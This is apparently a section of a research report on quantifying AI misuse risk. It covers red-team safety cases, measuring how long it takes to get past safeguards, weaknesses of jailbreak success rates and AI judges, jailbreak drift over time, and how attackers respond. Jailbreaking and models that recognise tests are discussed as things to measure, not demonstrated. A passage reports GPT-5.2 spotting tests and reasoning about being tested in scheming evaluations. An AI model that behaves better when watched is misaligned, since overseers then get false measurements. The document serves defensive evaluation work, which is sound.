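Clymer and colleagues apply this approach to AI misuse. Their paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. A hypothetical developer has a model that could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer must show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold, measured in deaths or financial damage per year.

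An attempt here means more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000 to spend. This definition excludes the curious users who probably account for most jailbreaks. It also excludes expert groups and governments, so the developer has to argue separately that the model would not give them dangerous help.

The calculation needs seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
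| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f_T(t) | How the time that people invest in an attempt varies | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t if the developer does not release the model | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unguarded model | The same experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
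| Q | Number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unguarded model | The same experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| E(r) | Time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | A red team |

The red team therefore supplies only one of the seven. To measure E(r), the developer writes requests that represent what a novice would need to ask, then records how many of them each red-team member gets answered and how long it takes. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give).

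Banning red team members would interrupt their search for jailbreaks, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time an attacker would need to get a new account. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the results for all members and extrapolates them to longer periods.

Measuring time instead of a percentage gives credit to a safeguard that eventually fails, as long as most attackers give up first. The UK AI Security Institute, which employed three of the paper's six authors, describes the calculation as the link between safeguards' performance in tests and overall risk.

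### From evasion time to expected harm

Without the model, the expected damage per year is:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral runs over all possible lengths of time, from zero upwards. It gives the average chance of success, with each length of time weighted by how many people invest it. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes a year, and multiplying by D turns that into damage. (The paper prints p_pre in this equation, apparently by mistake. That would make the risk without the model equal to the risk from an unguarded one, and the paper's own definitions require p_none.)

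With the guarded model, the expected damage is:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The added risk, or uplift, is R_post − R_none. The developer can't observe p_post directly, so Clymer and colleagues derive it from the curve for the unguarded model:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice with the unguarded model needs time r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, the same novice makes the same progress but needs an extra E(r) to get the answers. Suppose that Q is ten requests a week, so that 30 requests take three weeks. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another seven weeks, a novice has the same chance of success after ten weeks with the guarded model as after three weeks with the unguarded one. (E(r) is really a distribution, because some people evade safeguards faster than others, but a single value is enough to show how the equation works.)

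### A worked example

Suppose 20 novices make an attempt each year. Twelve stop after three weeks, six after ten and two after 40. The table shows invented chances of success for each group. The guarded figures follow from the unguarded ones if evasion takes seven weeks for 30 requests and 33 weeks for 70.

| Time invested | People a year | Without the model | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
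| 3 weeks | 12 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 weeks | 6 | 0.5% | 8% | 1% |
| 40 weeks | 2 | 3.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.5% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

The guarded model adds 0.06 successes a year, or about one every 17 years. If each success killed 1,000 people, the model would add 60 expected deaths a year. Without safeguards, it would add 0.9 successes a year, so the safeguards prevent 93% of the added harm.

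Half of the remaining added harm comes from the two people who persist for 40 weeks. A month-long red-team exercise would provide no direct evidence about them, so the developer would have to extrapolate.

"Success" in these equations means completed harm, so p_post combines the safeguards' failure rate with the harm rate. It also includes people who would have succeeded without the model, which is why the developer subtracts R_none. In the example, the guarded model raises the average chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, but that figure does not show how often the safeguards fail.

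The unguarded model offers a rough way to separate the two. It answers everything, so its success rate in the red-team sense is 100%, and its harm rate is the 4.5 percentage points it adds to a novice's chance of completing the attack. If the harm rate were the same for novices who got past the safeguards, the 0.3 points would mean that about 7% of novices got past them. However, the safeguards are modelled as slowing everyone down, so that many run out of patience, rather than as letting some novices through and blocking the rest.

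Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They acknowledge that some are false but think a developer can make all six err on the side of caution. One is that the model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Another is that novices send the same requests in the same order however hard the safeguards are to evade, though real attackers might skip a difficult question or take it to a different model. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although people may be more likely to try once they know that an attack works.

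Some choices in the red-team exercise are meant to compensate. For example, red-team members can start with the easiest requests, while a novice would have to ask for what the project needed next. Experts have to judge whether these choices are enough, because the exercise cannot show how real novices would behave.

### When a universal jailbreak appears

Safeguards that work on the day of release may fail later, when far more people are looking for ways around them. Clymer and colleagues simulated how quickly the danger would then grow on a service where novices begin attempts at random times. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak appears at a chosen time, and from then on the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the unguarded rate.

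In the simulation, risk rose quickly and then levelled off. It crossed the hypothetical developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, because an attempt takes a long time even with full help. The developer allows itself one month to respond, so it would respond before risk crossed the threshold.

The three-month figure comes from example inputs that the researchers chose, so it is not a forecast. To get one, a developer would have to run the simulation with its own estimates. A more dangerous model or a lower threshold would leave less time. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak does not encourage more people to try.

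The developer has to both notice the jailbreak and fix it in the time available. A developer that took ten weeks to notice and another month to respond would miss a three-month deadline. So Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release and to look for new attacks on social media and black markets, as an attacker would. If the developer cannot repair the safeguards in time, it may have to restrict access to the model.

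A delay can do harm even if the threshold isn't crossed. In the worked example, the unguarded model leads to 0.84 more successes a year than the guarded one. One month at that higher rate would add 0.07 expected successes, more than the guarded model adds in a normal year. The first month after a jailbreak would probably add less, since attempts take time, but a developer that responded slowly several times could lose much of the benefit of its safeguards.

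Restricting access also cannot take back what people have already gained from the model, as with the rocket group in Yemen. The developer cannot restrict access to a model that people can download, and the safety case does not cover such models.

For some harms, a month would be much too long. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, the developer would need safeguards that it could repair almost immediately, or strong evidence before release that no such jailbreak was likely to appear.

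### How many attacks a criminal group makes

Someone still has to estimate the attempt rate, a. Even for ransomware, a common crime in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, the number of attempts is mostly guesswork. Criminals publicise only their successes, and victims may not notice a failed attack or may keep it quiet to protect their reputation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes one such guess. It considers a group of about ten criminals who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, and first estimates how many attacks the group would attempt without useful help from AI. An attempt begins when the group tries to exploit a weakness in a particular company's system, so merely scanning the internet for weaknesses does not count.

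The researchers calculated the number of attempts per year in three ways:

- **Capacity.** They assumed that half of attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days. The average is 4.25 days, which they rounded up to five. Six people working full time could then make six attacks a week. The researchers halved this to allow for delays and poor coordination, which gave about 150 a year.
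- **History.** Records of known attacks suggested three or four successes per person per year. With an assumed success rate of 10%, each person would make about 35 attempts, or 350 for the group.
- **Motivation.** They supposed that the group needs one ransom payment a month to keep going. If 10% of attacks succeed and 30% of those victims pay, the group has to make 400 attempts a year.

The researchers estimated that a group of ten would make 200 attempts a year, with a plausible range of 75 to 500, giving most weight to capacity. They also considered a published count of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. Divided among roughly 3,000 criminals, that count comes to about 160,000 attempts each, so it probably includes every scan or fraudulent email. At that rate, a group of ten would make about 1.6 million attempts a year, 8,000 times the researchers' estimate.

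Two of the three results assume the same 10% success rate, so the three are not independent evidence that the answer is in the hundreds. If the true rate were 5%, the historical estimate would rise to 700 and the motivational one to 800.

If the analyst then multiplied 700 attempts by 5%, the historical error would cancel out, because the product would still be the 35 successes the records suggested. An estimate of total harm can therefore be more reliable than the attempt rate and success rate behind it, provided it is based on a count of actual harms. The final choice of 200 attempts loses this advantage. At a 10% success rate, it gives only 20 successes and six ransom payments, half the number the group supposedly needs to keep going.

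The number of such groups is even less certain. The researchers started with about 700 criminal affiliates of all sizes and filtered them by size, target and method until about ten groups remained, with a range of one to 40. Ten groups making 200 attempts each gives 2,000 attempts a year. The total would be 75 if both inputs were at their lowest and 20,000 if both were at their highest, although both are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

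To deal with such ranges, the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a plausible value for each input and multiplies the values together. This produces a range of possible totals instead of a single figure. When the researchers modelled the effect of AI in nine kinds of cyberattack, no one factor was consistently the main cause of the change in risk. This somewhat supports estimating all the factors, though an AI model supplied most of the estimates.

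### Whether the inputs are too uncertain

Critics can reasonably question the value of multiplying guesses. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a comparable range for the product would be a factor of about 54 either way. That could still be the difference between one disaster in ten years and one in 540 years.

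Clymer and colleagues concede much of this. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn developers to be cautious if a safety case depends heavily on its details. But they argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model.

Experience in other fields partly supports multiplying the three estimates. The National Research Council found that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten or more is not uncommon in mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards. It still considered the Department of Homeland Security's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes good enough for near-term decisions.

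But analysts can test a flood model against real floods, while nobody has a comparable record of disasters that novices caused with AI. The council thought it sensible to break terrorism risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but judged simply multiplying them inadequate because they influence one another. It also found many DHS models weak, partly because they were too complex for officials to understand or check. Writing down estimates does little for openness if outsiders cannot follow how they lead to the result.

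A rough estimate is enough to make a decision when every plausible value leads to the same choice. Suppose the developer in the worked example will accept up to 0.1 added successes a year. The guarded model adds 0.003 per attempt, so it stays within the limit for up to 33 attempts a year. The unguarded model adds 0.045 per attempt, so it exceeds the limit at three attempts a year. If experts agree that the number of attempts a year is somewhere between five and 30, the developer can release the guarded model but not the unguarded one.

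If the experts' range were five to 500 attempts a year, the calculation would not settle whether to release the guarded model. But it would show that a better estimate of attempts was worth paying for, which a red-team score alone would not. It would also show that a developer who accepted the same limit and released the model anyway was guessing that there would be no more than 33 attempts a year.

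Comparing two sets of safeguards on the same model is easier still, because the number of attempts and the damage per success multiply both results equally. These two factors do not affect which set is better or by what percentage it reduces the added risk, but they matter when a developer compares different kinds of harm or decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The cyber study suggests that attempts and damage are also the inputs experts disagree on most. Nine specialists estimated how AI would change each factor in the ransomware scenario, and their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. When an AI model stood in for the experts, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. The researchers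 advise against using their exact figures to make decisions for now.

An analyst who doubts an input can give it less weight. FEMA cut the weight of threat from 20% to 10% in the scores that guide some of its security grants, so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about terrorists. This limits the effect of a bad guess, but it also moves the decision closer to one based only on the success rate and the possible damage.

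Another way is to choose a cautious value for every input. Clymer and colleagues recommend caution but warn that too much would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies needlessly. Because the inputs are multiplied, a developer that tripled its best estimates of attempts, damage and added chance of success would calculate a risk 27 times its best estimate. It would be clearer to make each estimate as accurate as possible and add a single margin of safety at the end.

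A developer that wants to release its model has the opposite temptation. Nobody can observe *a* directly, so the developer could choose a low value and get a reassuring result that looks scientific. Outside experts could reduce this risk by setting the estimates before anyone sees the red team's results. The developer could still dispute them, but would have to do so openly.

This kind of safety case doesn't suit every harm, however careful the estimates are. It works best when an attacker needs many answers over several weeks, because each request gives the safeguards another chance to cause delay. If a handful of answers would be enough, E(r) may be too short to deter anyone. If the harm could take many forms, as with malicious software, the red team's set of requests may omit the one that an attacker would use. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing forms of the harm that are especially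 easy to get help with, reasoning that an attacker who fails at those would probably fail at the rest. They offer no solution for harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond, and leave these to future work.

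## Whether red-team success rates carry over to real users

People who would act on the success rate assume that an attack that works for a red team would also work for someone with worse intentions. People who multiply the three frequencies rely even more heavily on the test result carrying over to real users, because if the success rate is ten times too high, so is their estimate of expected harm.

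### What an attack success rate estimates

Two ASRs may estimate different things, even for the same model, if the tests differ in the mix of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack, the definition of success or the way testers combine repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers should settle all four before comparing ASRs.

In the researchers' drug-trial analogy, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. To conclude that the new treatment is better, a doctor has to assume that other patients resemble those in the trial and that survival matters more than side effects or cost. A doctor would also compare survival over the same period for both treatments.

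Researchers have made much the same mistake in published comparisons of jailbreaks. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The older attack got one response to each request, while the new one got 392, from which a program picked the most promising. By the retry formula, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the gap is little evidence of which attack is better.

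Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by sending 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks to an older model, Llama 2, without any jailbreak. With 50 tries per request, at least one try succeeded for 83% of requests. The original comparison had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each, and 88% for its best jailbreak. The judges and settings differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of a jailbreak's apparent power may come from the number of tries. If so, a user who gives up after one refusal would succeed much less often than one who keeps trying, even with the same technique.

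The number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. On one model, an attack that repeatedly revised its prompt succeeded on 64% of requests when allowed up to 25 responses per request, while a simpler attack succeeded on 32% with only one. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses, the simpler attack's success rate rose to 66% and the other's fell to 16%. They also cut the number of separate searches from five to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

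Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the plain requests as many tries as the attack gets, which would show how much the attack contributes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also compares a model's results under attack with a baseline.

### How much depends on the judge

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges. The crudest, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier that gives each response a risk score. The third is an AI model that checks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

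For one attack, keyword matching counted 96.0% of cases as successes, the classifier 62.7% and the AI judge 2.7%. The attack ranked first of the eight attacks by two of these methods and last by the third. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it doesn't help an attacker.

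The AI judge was not always the strictest, since another attack scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the AI judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so they could not say which judge was right in each case. Their models are small and their percentages don't apply to leading chatbots, but those chatbots' scores also depend on the judge.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges' verdicts on 596 responses with people's verdicts. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the successes people identified, and 83.5% of the successes it reported were real. Three general AI models used as judges seldom reported false successes but caught between 6% and 65% of the real ones. For every 100 real successes, the classifier would therefore report about 117 successes, including false ones, while the least sensitive general model would report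 six or seven and the most sensitive between 69 and 80.

Checking a judge once is not enough, because its accuracy can change with the attack and the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's responses do worse on another's, and that attacks can produce distorted text unlike anything the judge learned from. Chouldechova and colleagues show what this does to an ASR. If α is the true success rate, then on average:

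ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge catches. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge's TPR is 90% and its FPR is 30% for the first model, that model's ASR will be 60%. If its TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16% for the second, that model's ASR will be 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses.

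False positives matter most when the safeguards are good. If 1% of attacks truly succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and counts 5% of failures as successes would report a success rate of almost 6%, and about five-sixths of the reported successes would be false. Repeated tries make this worse. If an attacker gets 100 harmless responses to a request and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that the judge will wrongly flag at least one.

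### Judging the successes again

A second round of judging can remove many of these false successes. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful goals. A program scored the responses during the attacks, and a panel of AI judges then reconsidered each apparent success.

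Franco first used three judges and required two to agree, but one of them approved nearly everything. A revised version required at least four of five judges to agree. Confirmed successes fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 59.9% of the apparent successes against these models. If the panel was right, a tester who relied on the first score would have overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.7 to 6.5.

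The result still depends on how many judges have to agree. The table shows this for two kinds of attack that Franco ran on both models and on a later one, Fable 5.1.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

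Fable 5 does best in every row. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one judge is enough, and much better if all five must agree. (Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attack program, so its higher rates may partly reflect a stronger attacker.)

The second round of judging could remove false successes but not add ones the first program had missed, because the panel never saw those. Franco therefore treats the rates as lower bounds. In a small sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal, an objection or an educational framing, and most of those went on to supply what the attacker wanted. Keyword matching could have counted some of these responses as refusals.

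Two models' success rates can also differ because of behavior that a later update might change. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts in the table, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did respond, the more persistent of the two attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Empty responses do stop the attacker, but if Anthropic made Fable 5 return fewer of them, much of its advantage against that attack could disappear.

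### Differences between the test and real use

Franco warns that with millions of interactions a day, success rates like these mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. That would follow only if a substantial number of those interactions resembled the attacks in the test, and most people who use a chatbot are not pursuing a harmful goal. Franco also tested the models without the filters and monitoring that commercial services use, and acknowledges that these would lower the real rate.

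Those are two of many differences between a test and real use. Some make the test's success rate too high and others make it too low.

| Difference | Likely error in the test rate |
|---|---|
| Testers have more skill and practice than most users | Too high for ordinary users |
| Testers are few and have limited time, while the public has millions of people and many months | Too low for the best attack that the public will find |
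| Testers choose the harmful goals | Too high or too low |
| Testers work with account bans switched off | Too high |
| Testers obey the law | Too low |
| The test omits some of the service's other safeguards | Too high |
| The developer has since fixed the flaws that the testers found | Too high for those attacks |
| Attackers have since found new methods | Too low |
| The model recognises the test and behaves better | Too low |

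A developer may want some of these errors. Clymer and colleagues require their hypothetical developer to show that red-team members are more competent, on average, than the novices it is worried about, so the time the testers need is a cautious estimate of the time a novice would need. It would be a mistake to read the result as a forecast of what typical users will achieve.

A small team, even a skilled one, can miss an attack that the public would find. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would think of a certain jailbreak. A team of 400 people chosen at random would have a 96% chance of missing it, but if a million members of the public tried to break the model, about 100 of them would find it. Skilled testers would do better than a random team, though nobody knows by how much.

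The choice of goals can inflate a success rate when some of the "harmful" requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests, ten of which concerned political activities. The original comparison had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, as evidence that they broke the company's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten requests, and that seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A poor choice of goals can also hide failures. For example, OpenAI's difficult prompts produced no extremism failures, although real users encountered some.

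Account bans are easier to correct for, because a developer can add the time that an attacker would lose to them, as Clymer and colleagues propose. But testers cannot try illegal ways of getting a new account, so the developer has to ask experts how long those would take, and part of the correction depends on the experts' judgment.

It is less clear what to do about models that recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to say whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations. In tests for scheming or cheating, the model reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. None of these were jailbreak tests, and recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. But if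 it makes the model more cautious, the measured success rate will be too low.

These errors apply to different people, so they do not simply cancel out. A red-team success rate of 5% might be a large overestimate for someone who copies an old jailbreak from a website and a large underestimate for a group that spends months developing a new one.

### Whether test prompts and real prompts come from one distribution

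The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues assumes that users will send more prompts than the test contains, but not different ones.

Their experiments could not test this assumption, because the small "test" set and the large "deployment" set for each dangerous substance came from the same batch of AI-written prompts. The forecasts' accuracy therefore shows only that the method can extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a large set of similar ones.

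For ordinary users, the assumption seems roughly right over a few months. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own period of use and to older ones from when GPT-5.2 was in use. This let them separate errors caused by changes in what people asked from errors caused by an imperfect copy of the live service. With a perfect copy, their largest error in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would fail would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is small given that some failures are a hundred times as common as others.

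Attackers change their behaviour over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A developer who relied on the early figure would have underestimated the later one by a factor of 27.

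The attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up when the researchers retrained it every week. When the detector was set to wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, even though the detector supplied its own labels after the first month. However, the study probably understates how fast a determined attacker can adapt. The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. They also simulated part of the attack history by sampling jailbreaks according to their popularity on a website where people shared them.

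A sudden change would be worse for a forecast than a gradual one. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts leads to a forecast that the most effective of the next 100,000 will work 1% of the time. If somebody then publishes an attack that works half the time, and a single user tries it, the forecast is too low by a factor of 50. Testing more prompts of the old kind would not have prevented this error. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive. This should reduce the error, but it can't predict an attack that nobody has used yet.

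The assumption is therefore weakest for deliberate attackers, who are the main subject of misuse forecasts. A forecast from a fixed test still has some value as an estimate of what would happen if attackers learned nothing new.

### What a red-team rate can establish

A single confirmed success proves that the model can fail in that way, at least in the form the red team tested. The proof doesn't depend on how many people will try the attack or how representative the testers are. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming, which they call an "existence proof", but criticize comparisons of percentages.

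A red team can also measure the hours, tries or computing power needed to find a failure. Franco's automated attacks needed no human expert once they were running, and those that succeeded usually did so within the first one or two rounds of revision. Attackers with a similar program would therefore not need much patience, at least if the service had no other safeguards. The effort required is easier to carry over to real attackers than the success rate, because it describes what one attacker has to do and does not depend on the mixture of attacks the testers ran.

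Someone who would act on any easy route to a catastrophe may only need to know that the route exists and how much effort it takes. Multiplying the three frequencies requires the actual success rate among real users, and there are two ways to bring a test rate closer to it.

One is to reweight the test results by the attempts that a company observes. If w₁ is the share of real attempts that use the first kind of attack, s₁ is its success rate in the test, and so on for each of k kinds, then:

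estimated real success rate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Franco's counts for Opus 4.8 show how much the estimate depends on the mix of attacks. When a success required at least four judges to agree, a search that kept revising its prompt succeeded on 8.5% of goals, a single persuasive rewording on 3.0%, and fixed templates on 0.17% of attempts. If a company's logs showed that 90% of real attempts used templates, 9% a single rewording and 1% the search, the estimated success rate would be about 0.5%. If the shares were 40%, 40% and 20%, it would be about 3% for the same model and test results.

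The company would have to reweight the goals as well. The search succeeded on 3.3% of goals involving intellectual property and 18.6% of those involving child safety, so an average over all goals would be wrong for almost any particular group of attackers. The company would also need to recognise failed attempts in its logs, or the weights would be wrong. Even then, an attack that nobody has used yet would get a weight of zero, so reweighting can estimate today's success rate but is little help in predicting next year's.

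The other way is to replay real prompts to the new model, as Williams and colleagues did. This avoids estimating the weights, because a random sample of real conversations already contains each kind of request in its true proportion. It also makes the test harder for the model to recognise. The researchers used three measures of how often a model thought it was being tested, and on each one the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

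Replaying recorded conversations works less well for persistent attackers. Williams and colleagues generate only the model's next reply, so if the new model refuses, the recorded user cannot rephrase the request. In preliminary experiments, they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but those experiments concerned misbehaviour in general traffic, where few people try to defeat a safeguard. A developer interested in attackers could start with recorded attempts and have a red team take over after each refusal. This would keep real users' goals and opening messages and add the persistence that a replay leaves out.

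## Whether attempts change when an attack is known to work

A developer that estimates next month's failures from last month's count, or from last month's attempts multiplied by a success rate, usually assumes that about as many people will try. People who take the security view think the number of attempts depends on whether the attack works, since few people bother with one that fails and many may copy a successful one. An attack could therefore be rare today only because hardly anyone has heard of it.

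Let s be the success rate and A(s) the number of attempts people make at that rate. The number of failures is then A(s) × s. If attempts are fixed, halving s halves the failures. If attempts rise and fall in proportion to s, halving s also halves the attempts, and failures drop to a quarter. Attempts can also rise when s falls. Someone who needs one answer and keeps trying until they get it makes 1/s attempts on average, so halving s doubles their attempts and the number of failures stays the same. All three patterns could occur among different users of the same service.

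### Attackers who choose their targets

Terrorism analysts have had the same dispute over the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among its terms. A terrorist, unlike an earthquake, may choose a target because it is vulnerable or because an attack there would do the most damage. Threat then depends on vulnerability and consequence, so an analyst who estimates it separately can rank the targets wrongly.

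Cox also pointed out that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together. Suppose that two jailbreaks work and an attacker needs only one. Fixing either one may prevent nothing, but adding up their separate risks would make the fix seem to reduce the total. Cox instead proposed a two-level model, in which the defender predicts an attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that gives the best result after that response.

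The best response depends on what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker with two plans, perhaps against two port cities. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended city. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in both. The attacker can carry out only one plan and picks the one more likely to work. Their figures give these expected deaths:

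| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Defend only against B | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can learn nothing more always chooses B, so the defender should put all the defences there. An attacker who can check in advance whether B will work will switch to A whenever it won't, so splitting the defences is better. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the least bad worst case, which here is to defend against both.

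Checking a jailbreak in advance is much easier than checking a bomb plot, because an attacker can send the prompt and read the reply. The main risk is losing an account. The lower rows of the table are therefore probably the realistic ones for chatbots. Checking can also help defenders, because an attacker who can check both plans will find 28% of the time that neither would work, and call off the attack. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders may sometimes reduce threats by revealing credible information about their countermeasures.

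Attackers can also wait until an attack is likely to work. Suppose that the best public jailbreak works 5% of the time in nine weeks out of ten and 80% of the time in the tenth, until the developer patches it. The average success rate is 12.5%. An attacker who makes one attempt in each 80% week, and none in the others, averages 0.1 attempts and 0.08 successes a week. Multiplying the 0.1 attempts by the average success rate gives 0.0125 successes a week, less than a sixth of the true figure.

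Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for attackers and for natural hazards. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

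A counterexample shows that the formula can mislead, but not how often it does or whether a two-level model would do better with equally poor data. To predict an attacker's best response, a chatbot company would need to know what attackers want, how they hear about jailbreaks and what other tools they have. The company could still use the formula if it made a new estimate of attempts for each set of safeguards it considered.

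### Fixed attempts in a safety case

Clymer and colleagues model the number of novices who start an attempt as fixed, regardless of how hard the safeguards are to break or whether a jailbreak has appeared.

The hypothetical developer tries to limit the spread of attacks, for example by buying jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. A jailbreak that never reaches novices cannot encourage them to try, so these purchases make it somewhat safer to assume that attempts stay fixed.

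The assumption could matter a great deal if a universal jailbreak spread. In the earlier example of 20 novices a year, the model added 0.06 successes a year with safeguards and 0.9 without them. If news of the jailbreak tripled the number of attempts, the model would add 2.7 successes a year. The added harm would then be 45 times its original level instead of 15 times, and the developer would have less time to respond.

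It is hard to say how much news of a working attack would change the number of attempts. A newly published jailbreak may lead many people to try it, but an attempt in the safety case takes weeks, and the news is unlikely to make many of them want to kill. It could still lead people who already wanted to kill, but had dismissed the project as too difficult, to make an attempt. Assuming a fixed number of attempts therefore seems more reasonable for mass-casualty attacks than for misuse that takes a minute, and a cautious developer could repeat the calculation with several values for that number.

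### More failures after a patch

Suppose people try an attack 100 times a month and it works 80% of the time, causing 80 model failures. A newspaper then describes the attack, and attempts rise to 10,000 a month. The developer's patch cuts the success rate to 4%, but the model now fails 400 times a month. A team that tracks only the success rate would report a twenty-fold improvement, even though there are five times as many failures.

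Both would be right. The patch would still have been worthwhile, because without it there would have been 8,000 failures. To keep failures at 80, the developer would have had to cut the success rate to 0.8%.

Whether harm has risen depends on who the newcomers are. Suppose 10% of the original successes led to harm, which was eight cases a month. After the patch, the original users' 100 attempts produce four successes and 0.4 harms. The newcomers account for the other 396 successes. If the newcomers are all just curious and cause no harm, harm has fallen by 95% while failures have risen fivefold. Harm returns to eight cases a month only if about 1.9% of the newcomers' successes lead to it.

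### When dangerous users succeed more often

The success rate and the harm rate can also depend on each other. Suppose 1,000 people each try an attack once. Of these, 990 are curious and would do no harm with the answer. The other ten are capable and malicious. They get past the safeguards more often, and 30% of their successes lead to harm.

| | Curious | Capable and malicious | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
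| Attempts | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 5% | 60% | 5.55% |
| Failures of the model | 49.5 | 6 | 55.5 |
| Harm rate | 0% | 30% | 3.24% |
| Expected harms | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

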